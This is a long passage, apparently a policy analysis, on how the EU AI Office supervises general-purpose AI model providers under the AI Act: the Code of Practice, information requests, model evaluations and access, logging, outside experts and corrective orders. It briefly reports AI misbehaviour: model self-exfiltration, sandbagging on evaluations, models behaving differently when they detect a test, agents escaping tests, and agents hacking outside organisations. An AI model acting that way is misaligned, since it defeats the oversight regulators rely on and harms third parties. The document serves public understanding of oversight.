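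The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. According to the legal text in Prighter's *Article 55*, these include risks from a model's development as well as from its release or use. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, which is relevant to whether the duties apply to models still in testing.

The third duty is to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay". Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. The Commission also counts major cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's parameters and "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model copies its own parameters out of the company's control.

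Finally, the provider must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. A thief who copies the parameters can run the model without the provider's safeguards.

None of this specifies how much testing is enough or what level of risk a company may accept. The Code of Practice is meant to provide that detail.

### How the Code turns the duties into documents

The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53, and its chapter on safety and security corresponds to Article 55. The safety chapter focuses on the four kinds of risk for which the office is recruiting specialists, including cyberattacks and loss of control.

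The central document under the Code of Practice is the Safety and Security Framework, in which a company sets out how it assesses and reduces systemic risk across its models, and which risks it would consider unacceptable. The company then writes a Model Report for each model, with the test results, the safeguards it has chosen and its reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. Signatories submit both documents to the AI Office.

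Suppose a company's framework treats a model as unacceptable if it gives untrained people substantial help making a known pathogen. The model report would have to describe the experiments behind the company's claim that its new model, with safeguards in place, does not. The AI Office can then check the report against the framework and ask whether the experiments were good enough. Without the framework, the company could choose its standard after seeing the results.

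Because each company writes its own standard, a firm could set a lenient limit and comply with it fully. The AI Office therefore has to judge the framework itself, which requires more expertise than checking that the paperwork exists.

The Code also sets specific deadlines for incident reports, which the Act requires only "without undue delay". A signatory has two days to send a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a major cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

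Commitment 8 of the safety chapter deals with who is responsible inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis that DG CONNECT published in October, explains that a provider must assign four responsibilities and describe them in its framework:

- risk oversight, which means supervising how the company manages systemic risk;
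- risk ownership, the direct responsibility for managing a particular risk;
- support and monitoring for the people who own the risks;
- risk assurance, an internal or external check that the arrangements work.

The people with these roles must have enough staff, money, information and computing power to do their jobs, and the company must promote a "healthy risk culture". The analysis concentrates on how to divide the responsibilities because it finds that this still needs the most clarification, more than a year after the Code came out. A company can easily document who is responsible, but a safety team that has to ask the product team for computing time can still be refused.

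### Who has signed

According to Euronews, 26 companies were among the first to sign, in August 2025. The official list later grew to 28 names, according to an earlier version of the European Commission page, but had shrunk to 21 by early September 2026. One name, AI Studio Delta, was new, and eight were missing, none of them a leading developer of advanced models. The eight may have withdrawn, which signatories can do at any time, or the Commission may have tidied up the list.

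The Code's major signatories still included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, the developer of Grok, has signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show compliance with the transparency and copyright obligations by other means. TechInformed reported that xAI criticised the rest of the Code for "overreach".

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code, objecting that it would hold back innovation and accusing Europe of "heading down the wrong path on AI". In May 2026 Christoph called Meta the most prominent non-signatory, and it was still absent from the list in September. The best-known Chinese developers had not signed at the start, and they were also still absent in September. Their absence matters because several of the strongest models with downloadable parameters come from China, and a provider cannot recall a model once people have copied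 it to their own machines.

The list does not show which companies have systemic-risk models, since any provider of a general-purpose model can sign.

### What a signature changes

A company has the same legal duties whether or not it signs the Code, but signing changes how it proves that it complies. The Commission concentrates on whether signatories follow the Code. Other companies must report their own measures and explain why these satisfy the Act.

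The European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing suggests that companies that haven't signed the Code do a "gap analysis", comparing their own measures with those in the Code. Meta rejected the Code but could still end up making this comparison. The Commission also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they work.

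When the Commission sets a fine for a signatory of the Code, it may treat commitments the company has carried out as a mitigating factor.

Signing the Code gives companies limited protection, since the office can still conclude that a signatory has broken the Act. The Code is a temporary tool until harmonised standards are ready. These are technical norms that European standards bodies are expected to write for the Act, and they will give companies a presumption of compliance that the Code does not. In the first year, the office treated signatories that hadn't yet implemented everything in the Code as acting in good faith, but that leniency ended in August 2026.

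Christoph argues that the office should make the difference in treatment between signatories and non-signatories visible, so that other companies have a reason to sign. This would work only if the office actually scrutinized non-signatories more closely. With so few staff, it might instead question signatories most, because it knows more about them, and be slow to contact the others.

The AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027, and signatories will have to decide whether to sign the new version. The Commission can go further and adopt an implementing act that gives the Code "general validity within the Union".

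## How the office obtains information from providers

Most of what the AI Office knows about a model comes from the company that built it. The office can talk to the company informally, read the reports the company must file, listen to customers and insiders, or send a formal demand under Article 91 of the AI Act.

### Informal dialogue

The office prefers technical compliance dialogues. The AI Act does not mention them, so they have no legal deadline or required form. Mätzler, whose firm Prighter represents model providers, calls the office's approach before August 2026 "very cooperative".

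Informal dialogue helps both sides. An engineer can explain a half-finished test without a lawyer approving every sentence, and the office may hear about problems it would not have known to ask about. But the company chooses what to show, and the Commission would struggle to punish a misleading remark. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider that "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". That wording could cover a dialogue, but it directly follows a reference to Article 91 requests, and a company would argue that it covers only answers to those requests.

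Article 91 also lets the office start a "structured dialogue" with a provider before it sends a formal request. The dialogue is a more serious step because of its effect on the deadline for fines. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the procedural rules for these cases, gives the Commission five years to fine a provider for a breach, and an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period.

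### Reports that providers must file

Providers must send the office compute notifications and incident reports without being asked, and signatories of the Code of Practice must also send safety frameworks and model reports. Incident reports are the hardest of these to supervise, because the company usually learns of the incident first and decides whether it is serious enough to report. In early September 2026, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about agents that had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. Without that date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay", as the Act requires. Regnier did say that such reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about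 the measures they planned.

### Complaints and whistleblowers

The office has three channels for people outside a provider's management.

| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream complaints channel | Companies whose AI systems contain another company's model | Breaches of the rules for models | No |
| AI Act complaints tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the office alone supervises | No |
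| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Models, and systems within the office's remit | Yes, if the person wishes |

Article 89 of the Act gives downstream companies the right to complain. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, a complaint must give the model provider's point of contact, describe the facts, cite the relevant provisions and explain why the company believes the provider broke them. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) adds that the complainant must show that it is a downstream provider and email a signed form.

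A small software firm might hesitate to complain about the supplier of the model it depends on. The accused company can see the complaint file when it exercises its rights of defence, as PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out, and the Commission keeps the complainant's personal data for ten years after closing the file. The procedural rules reduce the risk to complainants a little, because the accused company cannot see the file until the Commission has issued preliminary findings, and the Commission must redact confidential information. If a complaint leads to proceedings, the complainant can also comment before the Commission closes them without a fine.

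The general public has no equivalent channel for complaints about models. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* expressly excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of model providers. A novelist who suspects that a company trained its model on pirated books cannot use the public form, and can use the downstream channel only if they also sell an AI system built on a model. The novelist could still write to the office, which can act on its own initiative. But the gap is odd in a law with a copyright duty, since rights holders often have the evidence.

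Whistleblowers are the most likely source of information that a company has deliberately left out, such as an alarming test result. According to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026), the office opened a channel for them in November 2025 that employees, contractors, shareholders and board members can use. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page describes a secure inbox through which the office can ask anonymous whistleblowers follow-up questions.

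EU law has protected these whistleblowers against retaliation only since August 2026. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), the protection covers people whose contracts come under EU law. Many of the researchers who train the most advanced models work in California, so they would have to rely mainly on anonymity, though AIWI notes that some may qualify for separate protection through the US financial regulator, the SEC.

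### What an Article 91 request must contain

Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can demand the documents that a provider must draw up under Articles 53 and 55, along with any further information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". It can also send a request because the scientific panel has asked for one. Every request must state:

- its legal basis and purpose;
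- the information the provider must supply;
- the period for answering;
- the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

The provider or its EU representative must answer, through people legally authorized to act for it. A company can let its lawyers reply, but it remains fully responsible for what they write.

The Commission sets the deadline for an answer case by case, since the Act does not specify a number of days. Under its procedural rules, the Commission must weigh the company's ability to defend itself against the need to move quickly. The period starts on the next working day. A company that needs longer must ask before the deadline and give reasons, and the Commission then considers whether the delay would harm the investigation.

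The company must send its documents digitally with a qualified electronic signature, which EU law treats as equivalent to a handwritten one. The documents count as received on the day the Commission acknowledges them. A file that does not open or contains malware does not count as received, but the company gets a chance to correct the problem.

The procedural rules also provide for real-time information sharing through a direct connection between a provider's computers and the Commission's. The Commission decides how the sharing works and how long it lasts. The rules give no examples, but one plausible use would be a running count of attempts to use a model for cyberattacks.

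The office probably also cannot force a provider to answer every question. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission cannot force a company to give answers that amount to admitting an infringement, although it can demand documents that prove one. If the courts apply this to the AI Act, the office could demand the logs of an incident but could not make the provider admit that it had reported the incident too late.

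### Simple requests and binding decisions

In competition law, the Commission can ask for information by simple request or by decision. A company does not have to answer a simple request and risks a fine only if its answer is incorrect or misleading. A decision obliges the company to answer fully and on time, and the company can challenge it in court.

Article 91 does not distinguish between a simple request and a decision. The legislators knew about this distinction, because the AI Omnibus introduced it for AI systems, but they made no comparable change to Article 91. Under the new Article 75a, the office can use several of its powers over systems "by simple request or by decision" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 75a*). A decision must mention the right to go to the Court of Justice and warn of fines for incomplete answers as well as false ones (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory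 and enforcement powers of the AI Office*).

This leaves the status of the August letters, titled "Simple request for information", somewhat unclear. Read literally, Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that "failed to comply with a request" under Article 91, without any second letter. In The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, calls refusing an information request "finable on its own" and makes no exception for simple requests. However, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a process in which the Commission can send another request if a company doesn't answer, and the company risks a fine for silence only after that.

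The Commission seems to have borrowed the two steps from competition law, although Article 91 does not require them. This is probably wise for a first use of the power, since a company fined for ignoring a "simple" request would tell the Court that it had understood the word to mean a reply was optional. However, the second step causes delay, because an unwilling company can wait until the second deadline to reply.

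The separate fine for incorrect or misleading answers exists because a company with something to hide would otherwise have little reason to reveal it. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, but not that the model was unsafe or that the company broke any other rule. The maximum fine is the same as for breaching the safety duties. Competition law sets a lower cap for misleading answers (1 percent of turnover) than for the infringement itself (10 percent).

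### The first requests, August 2026

A Commission spokesman told MLex that the requests of 24 August went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The Commission publicly confirmed the number on 1 September. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026), a report from the news agency AFP, describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

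Regnier divided the requests into two strands, one on safety and security and the other mainly on copyright and transparency. Virkkunen told Euractiv that in the first strand, the Commission asked how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after its release. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties.

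Virkkunen said that, on copyright, the Commission contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions.

Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, while MLex and AFP give that figure for all the requests. Both can be true if almost every recipient was asked about copyright and a smaller group, the developers of the most advanced models, was also asked about safety.

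The Commission did not publish the names of the companies that received requests. Virkkunen confirmed that some developers of "the most advanced" models had received them and said others had not because the office was already in close dialogue with them. Agence Europe reported that the requests went mainly to firms not yet in informal contact with the office, according to Cornelißen. *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, an article that draws on the Italian news agency ANSA, noted that the Commission acknowledged recent contacts with OpenAI and Anthropic about cybersecurity without saying whether either had received a request. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply to Euractiv's questions.

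According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), Euronews reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about security incidents that summer. Virkkunen's statement then mentioned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use, which were also the subjects of the August letters. She may have been describing those letters or a later set. If she meant the August letters, both companies were probably among the first recipients. The Commission has confirmed the number of companies and the two strands, but its public statements from August and September do not establish whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google received a request in the first round.

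If Agence Europe is right, the office used its formal power mainly to seek information from companies that had avoided working closely with it. This is some evidence against the worry that a short-staffed office would question only the companies it already knew. It also means that some developers of the most capable models could keep answering informally, where the threat of a fine for a misleading answer is weaker.

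### How far the office can check the answers

Three think tanks, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell. They argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about training compute and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

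The office can check compute roughly by arithmetic. Take a company that reports 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold for systemic risk, for a model that it trained on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second. At half that speed, the total would be:

10,000 × 0.5 × 10^15 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.9 × 10^25

That is more than four times the reported figure, far beyond the 30 percent error the Commission accepts. The company may have a good explanation, such as failed experiments, which do not count, but the office can demand that explanation and the supporting logs.

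However, the provider also supplies the figures for the number of chips and the length of the training run. Article 91 applies only to the provider, so the Commission cannot use it to compel answers from a cloud company that rented out the chips or an outside laboratory that tested the model. In competition cases, the Commission can question third parties. Article 89 allows the office to take "the necessary actions to monitor" providers, which gives it a basis for asking others to help, but they could refuse.

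The office also has narrower powers to search premises when it investigates models. Article 75a allows on-site inspections for AI systems, but the articles on models contain no equivalent. A company whose chatbot runs on its own model is subject to both sets of rules, so an inspection concerning the chatbot might uncover documents about the model. It is unclear whether the Commission could use them in a case about the model. EU officials would also need American consent to search an office in San Francisco.

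Claims about what a model can do are easier to verify because Article 92 allows the Commission to test the model. The cybersecurity agency ENISA was already testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, according to Cornelißen. The August requests also give the office many companies' answers on similar subjects, so it can ask why one developer gives outside evaluators much less access than its competitors do.

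Past events are the hardest to check. A new test cannot show how often an agent escaped from an earlier test, or whether managers ignored a warning. The office needs logs or accounts from insiders or victims to establish such facts, and this evidence may arrive late. In September 2026, for example, researchers published details of an attack that OpenAI agents had carried out in May on RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

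A provider that gives a false answer remains at risk for years. Each formal request restarts the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a normal maximum of ten years. The Commission can also reopen a case that it closed based on incomplete or misleading information. Staff in the industry often move to competitors, so a company cannot count on a lie staying secret that long.

A vague answer is safer for the company than a false one, but the Commission can more easily show that an answer is incomplete if the question was precise. The quality of the information therefore depends heavily on the staff who write the questions. Mätzler judges from the first requests that the office "has done its homework".

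## How the office tests a model

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. This power is needed because even a provider's honest answers can leave the office unsure what a model can do, as the provider may never have run the right test.

### When the Commission can test

The office can evaluate a model on either of two grounds. If the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient to judge whether a provider meets its duties, the office may test the model to assess compliance, whether or not the model carries systemic risk. It may also evaluate models with systemic risk to investigate those risks at EU level, particularly after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

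How quickly the office can start testing depends on its ground for doing so. If it doubts the documentation of a mid-sized model, it must first request information and find the answers insufficient. If it suspects that a frontier model could help someone attack a power grid, it can go straight to testing. *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), by the technology industry association CCIA Europe, cites both grounds but overlooks this difference when it asks the Commission to treat model access as "a measure of last resort".

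Under Article 92, the office must consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model. The Board cannot veto the evaluation, but its members represent national governments, so the French representative would presumably learn of a plan to test a French company's model.

The office may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting access, to discuss the provider's internal tests, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. The office may have reason to skip this step, because the provider learns from it which weakness interests the office.

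A request for access must contain much the same details as a request for information, along with the Commission's reasons. The procedural rules of July 2026 provide for a formal decision, which a provider could probably challenge in the EU courts. A lawsuit does not automatically suspend a Commission decision, so the provider would have to give access to the model in the meantime unless it persuaded a judge to suspend the decision. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, had complained that the draft rules gave providers no way to contest the terms of access before complying, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). The final articles on access do not add a way to do so.

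### What access can include

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the procedural rules, Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission's powers began. Article 2 requires the Commission to specify in its decision the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, including the time limit. It also lists kinds of access that go far beyond what a customer gets.

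If the office wanted to know whether a model could break into a hospital's computer network, each kind of access would help answer a different part of the question.

| Access | What an evaluator could find out |
|---|---|
| Application programming interface (API), the connection customers use | How often the model refuses to help with an attack, and how good its help is when it doesn't refuse |
| Internal access | Whether a version without the usual refusals can complete the attack |
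| Source code | Whether the filter against hacking requests works broadly or only catches phrases from well-known tests |
| Weights, the model's parameters | How easily someone who stole the model could retrain it to stop refusing |
| Hosting infrastructure | Whether an intruder could copy the weights from the company's servers |
| Inspecting and changing the system state | Whether the model acts differently if the evaluator pauses it halfway and removes signs that it is in a test |

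The Commission can also ask for every level of access the provider's employees have. This is useful because an outsider may not know which internal tools exist and so cannot ask for them by name.

Uuk (2026) argues in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that testing through an API alone would miss some systemic risks. He cites METR, an independent organisation that tests advanced models, which warned that its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning deliberate underperformance. An evaluator who sees only a model's final answers cannot tell whether it failed a hacking test on purpose or lacked the skill. An evaluator with access to the model's reasoning or internal workings has a better chance of telling the difference.

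Uuk also wanted the rules to guarantee access to a model both before and after the provider adds its safety measures. Testing the first version shows what the model can do, and testing the second shows how much risk remains for the public. The final text does not mention the two versions, but a provider's safety staff would normally work with both, so the clause on employee access probably covers them.

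The decision may set minimum requirements for the model's speed and capacity too. These sound like details, but a slow connection can ruin an evaluation. If a model fails a task in all of 100 attempts, an evaluator can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its success rate is below about 3 percent. That is little comfort if an attacker can try thousands of times, so evaluators repeat their tests. Take a set of 2,000 tasks, each run ten times and using 100,000 tokens per run:

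2,000 × 10 × 100,000 = 2 × 10^9 tokens

The tests would take 23 days at 1,000 tokens per second and about 11 hours at 50,000. Article 2 also forbids technical or other constraints that "materially impede" an appropriate evaluation, so a provider could not formally comply and then limit the Commission to a very low rate of requests.

CCIA Europe called the access in the draft unlimited and "clearly disproportionate". It wanted the API to be the preferred method, with deeper access kept separate because of the risk to trade secrets. It also complained that the list of access types seemed open-ended. The Commission responded by making the list explicitly open-ended in the final text, where access "may include but is not limited to" all the levels open to employees.

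Providers did gain a sentence requiring that the access be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". It appears to be new and is close to the wording AI & Partners had proposed. If the office only wants to check whether a model refuses questions about nerve agents, for example, it would struggle to justify asking to inspect the company's servers.

The industry's fear of leaks is reasonable, since a copy of the weights would be among the most valuable files the Commission had ever held. But evaluators could use the weights on the provider's own machines without receiving a copy, which would be safer for most tests.

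### The dispute over logging

The Commission may also require a provider to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access to the model. A provider that could read the test questions could train the model on them, and the next tests would then measure memory more than ability. Uuk supported the rule for a similar reason, arguing that providers might watch the tests and adapt the model's behaviour.

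CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to delete the rule. Companies use logs to detect intruders, and Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to protect those models against attack. If a criminal stole an evaluator's password while logging was off, the company might not notice the break-in. CCIA Europe added that data protection, cybersecurity and financial regulators may require the same logs, and suggested controlled test environments that would keep logging on.

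The rule changed little between the draft and the final text. According to PPC Land, the draft allowed the Commission to make providers "disable and remove" logging measures, while the final text mentions only disabling them. The draft already required that this be necessary for "the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation process".

That condition allows a compromise. A provider could record when and from where the Commission's account connected, without storing the questions or the answers. This would catch most misuse of a stolen password and still keep the test secret. The regulation does not require the Commission to accept this arrangement, but a refusal would be hard to defend if it protected the test equally well.

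### Choosing outside experts

The Commission can find experts in three ways. It can publish a call for expressions of interest and build a standing list, from which it can later pick people without a new selection procedure. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Or it can buy the service under the EU's ordinary procurement rules. Using the list or the panel is faster, which matters when a company releases a new model every few months.

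Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a provider, and any earlier evaluation the expert carried out for the Commission. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The draft set this period at exactly 12 months.

None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert. The Commission must weigh the recent contract of an engineer who left an AI company nine months ago, but it could still appoint them. If the engineer left three years ago, the words "at least" mean that the Commission may consider the contract but does not have to.

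Other EU bodies are stricter. Uuk notes that the European Medicines Agency bars experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. He did not want to copy that rule immediately, because few people can evaluate a frontier model and many of them work for the companies that build such models. He proposed ignoring past ties until August 2028 and applying tougher limits after that. He also proposed banning experts from joining a provider for 12 months after an evaluation. The Commission adopted neither idea, but it did add a compulsory declaration of interests, which Uuk had also requested, and a power to dismiss an expert whose independence comes into serious doubt.

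CCIA Europe's objections to the rules on experts had mixed success:

| Objection to the draft | Final text |
|---|---|
| Providers cannot formally object to an expert | They may submit reasoned observations, but have no veto |
| One expert could test the models of several competitors | Still allowed, though the Commission must consider earlier appointments |
| The Commission only has to "take into account" an expert's security protocols | It must also assess them, and the expert must maintain them throughout |
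| Experts have no duty to delete data afterwards | Article 78(2) of the AI Act now applies to them, which requires deletion once the data is no longer needed |
| The Commission can appoint panel members directly | Unchanged |

The provider's right to comment is limited, because the Commission may dismiss an expert over a provider's observations only if they "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert fails the Act's criteria, and even then it does not have to. The clause also cites the wrong paragraph, which suggests someone inserted text late in the drafting. Still, a company often knows things about an expert that the Commission doesn't, such as an old lawsuit or a consulting job for a rival, and the right gives it a formal way to report them.

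CCIA Europe argued that the AI Act does not give the panel's members the task of evaluating models. This is CCIA Europe's weakest point, because Article 92 expressly names the panel as a source of experts. A better objection is that a member who helped raise the alarm about a model could then test it. The rules allow this, but the Commission could easily avoid it by choosing someone else.

### Contractors and in-house testing

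With a safety unit of about 40 people, the office relies on contractors for much of the technical work. In 2025 it prepared a tender worth €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the notice for this tender, divides the work into six lots:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks;
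- cyberattacks;
- loss of control;
- harmful manipulation;
- sociotechnical risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use a model;
- software, cloud infrastructure and methods for testing agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

For the five risks, the contractors run workshops with the office to work out how harm could occur and where to set thresholds. They then develop tests that the Commission keeps private so that companies cannot prepare for them. On request, they also carry out red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model.

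FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, is leading the three-year work on CBRN risks. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which specialises in risk modelling. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), its February announcement, lists assessments of frontier models among the planned results. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor for red-teaming on manipulation. The sociotechnical lot went to the consultancy Technopolis Group, which had helped the office prepare the Code of Practice.

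If the six lots were equal and each ran for three years, the budget would be about €500,000 per lot per year. That is enough to produce a good set of private tests, but not to evaluate every major release in depth in all five risk areas.

The contracts also do not by themselves authorise anyone to test a model under Article 92. The Commission would first have to appoint the contractor as an independent expert and check its ties to AI companies. Specialist evaluators often work for those companies too, so the most experienced firms may have the most ties to declare.

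The Commission has some testing ability of its own. In 2025 the AI Office took part in a joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that study advanced AI. The office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests of agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). However, a cooperative exercise is easier than an evaluation that a company's lawyers will later challenge.

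The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, also provides expertise. In February 2026, its researchers and the AI Office published a paper in *Science* on how evaluations can give meaningful information about risk without an excessive burden (European Commission, *New paper in Science*, 2026). CCIA Europe and the office disagree about much the same question, and a published method would help the office defend the scale of a test in court.

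More testing capacity is due in 2027. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) acknowledges that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. It promises funding for an EU evaluation capacity that must cover cybersecurity and may cover other fields, such as biology. This capacity would support the office's regulatory work and help providers comply with the Act and the Code. Combining those roles is risky because an evaluator that had approved a company's safeguards would be poorly placed to investigate them. If the evaluator had recently worked under contract for the company, the rules on experts would require the Commission to take that into account.

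In the meantime, the office can also read the results of tests run by others. The Code requires providers to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff, and to send the office any available reports from external evaluations with the Model Report. These tests cost the office little, but the provider chooses the evaluator and agrees the terms of access.

### ENISA's access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra

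ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has done the EU's most visible testing so far, having gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 after months of negotiation. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security flaws. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for letting selected organisations try the model. The Commission did not confirm until 10 September that ENISA had access and was testing the model.

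OpenAI was quicker to give access. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the company's talks with the EU, had written to the Commission to offer access to an earlier model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, ENISA had access to it within about a week.

The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) presents the tests as one of the first clear examples of the AI Act at work, but also describes Anthropic's arrangement as voluntary. "Voluntary" fits the evidence better. In the statement quoted in The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), Commission spokesman Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" and did not mention a decision under Article 92.

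In a voluntary arrangement, the company decides when access begins and which version the tester receives. ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission disclosed which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA had, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was testing the model's full abilities or a version with extra safeguards. Under Article 92, the Commission could have specified the version and a deadline, and fined a provider that refused.

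What a test needs to measure also depends on its purpose. ENISA and the JRC are due to open a secure testing platform by the end of 2026, where public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure can try out AI for cyber defence. The European Commission says the platform is not meant for checking compliance with the AI Act, because that takes different skills and resources. A hospital's security team wants to know whether a model finds the holes in its network, while the AI Office needs to know what the same model would do for an attacker and whether the provider's safeguards would prevent that.

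ENISA's September tests could still help the office, for example by showing that a model is more capable than its provider reported. The office might then have grounds to evaluate the model itself.

Cornelißen's chronology of the Commission's steps up to 13 September includes the information requests and ENISA's tests, but no Article 92 evaluation. On 11 September, Regnier said the Commission could evaluate models. A month later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. It is unclear whether that investigation has led to a formal evaluation of either company's models. The articles on access and experts do not require the Commission to announce an evaluation or publish its results, so one could begin without the public knowing.

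## Corrective orders, interim measures and fines

If the AI Office concludes that a provider is breaking the rules or that its model is dangerous, the Commission can require changes under Article 93 of the AI Act, impose a fine under Article 101, or do both. In its procedural rules of July 2026, the Commission also gave itself an emergency power that part of the industry considers unlawful.

### What the Commission can require

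Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request three kinds of measure from a provider "where necessary and appropriate". Although the Act calls these requests, the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply.

| Measure | Further condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comply with Articles 53 and 54 | None | Publish a missing summary of the training data, or appoint a representative in the EU |
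| Reduce a systemic risk | An evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level | Add safeguards against requests for help with cyberattacks |
| Restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it | None | Limit the model to vetted customers, or take it off the EU market |

The AI Office can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only on the basis of a formal evaluation. ENISA's voluntary tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra would not be enough, and neither would a whistleblower's documents, however alarming. The office could only use them as a reason to run its own evaluation.

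Under Article 93, the Commission can demand a safety measure such as a better filter only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk. The article sets no such condition for taking a model off the market, so, read literally, it requires less evidence for the harsher measure. A provider would argue that the legislators cannot have meant this, because the Commission could then avoid the evidence requirement by choosing the harsher measure. The Commission could reply that some emergencies leave no time for an evaluation, for example if a model's agents are already breaking into outside networks. In most cases the EU's general principle of proportionality would narrow the gap, since the Commission would have to show that a milder measure would not have worked.

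Another gap in the Commission's power to order compliance under Article 93 is that it covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which contains the safety duties for models with systemic risk. Suppose a provider keeps the weights of a frontier model on poorly protected servers. The Commission can fine the provider for breaching Article 55, but to order better protection it would first need an evaluation, or would have to threaten to restrict the model. The Act's preamble, reproduced on the legal website Springlex, describes requests for measures as a way to enforce providers' obligations, without excluding any. But judges use a preamble to interpret unclear articles, and Article 93 is clear on this point.

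Providers have a right to comment before the Commission requests a measure. Article 94 of the Act gives them the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation, which normally include at least ten working days to respond. In urgent cases the Commission can act first and hear the provider afterwards.

### Recalling a model

The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" only for AI systems. Withdrawing a system means stopping it from reaching the market, and recalling it means getting it back from the organisations that use it, or disabling it. What these words mean for a model depends on who has the weights.

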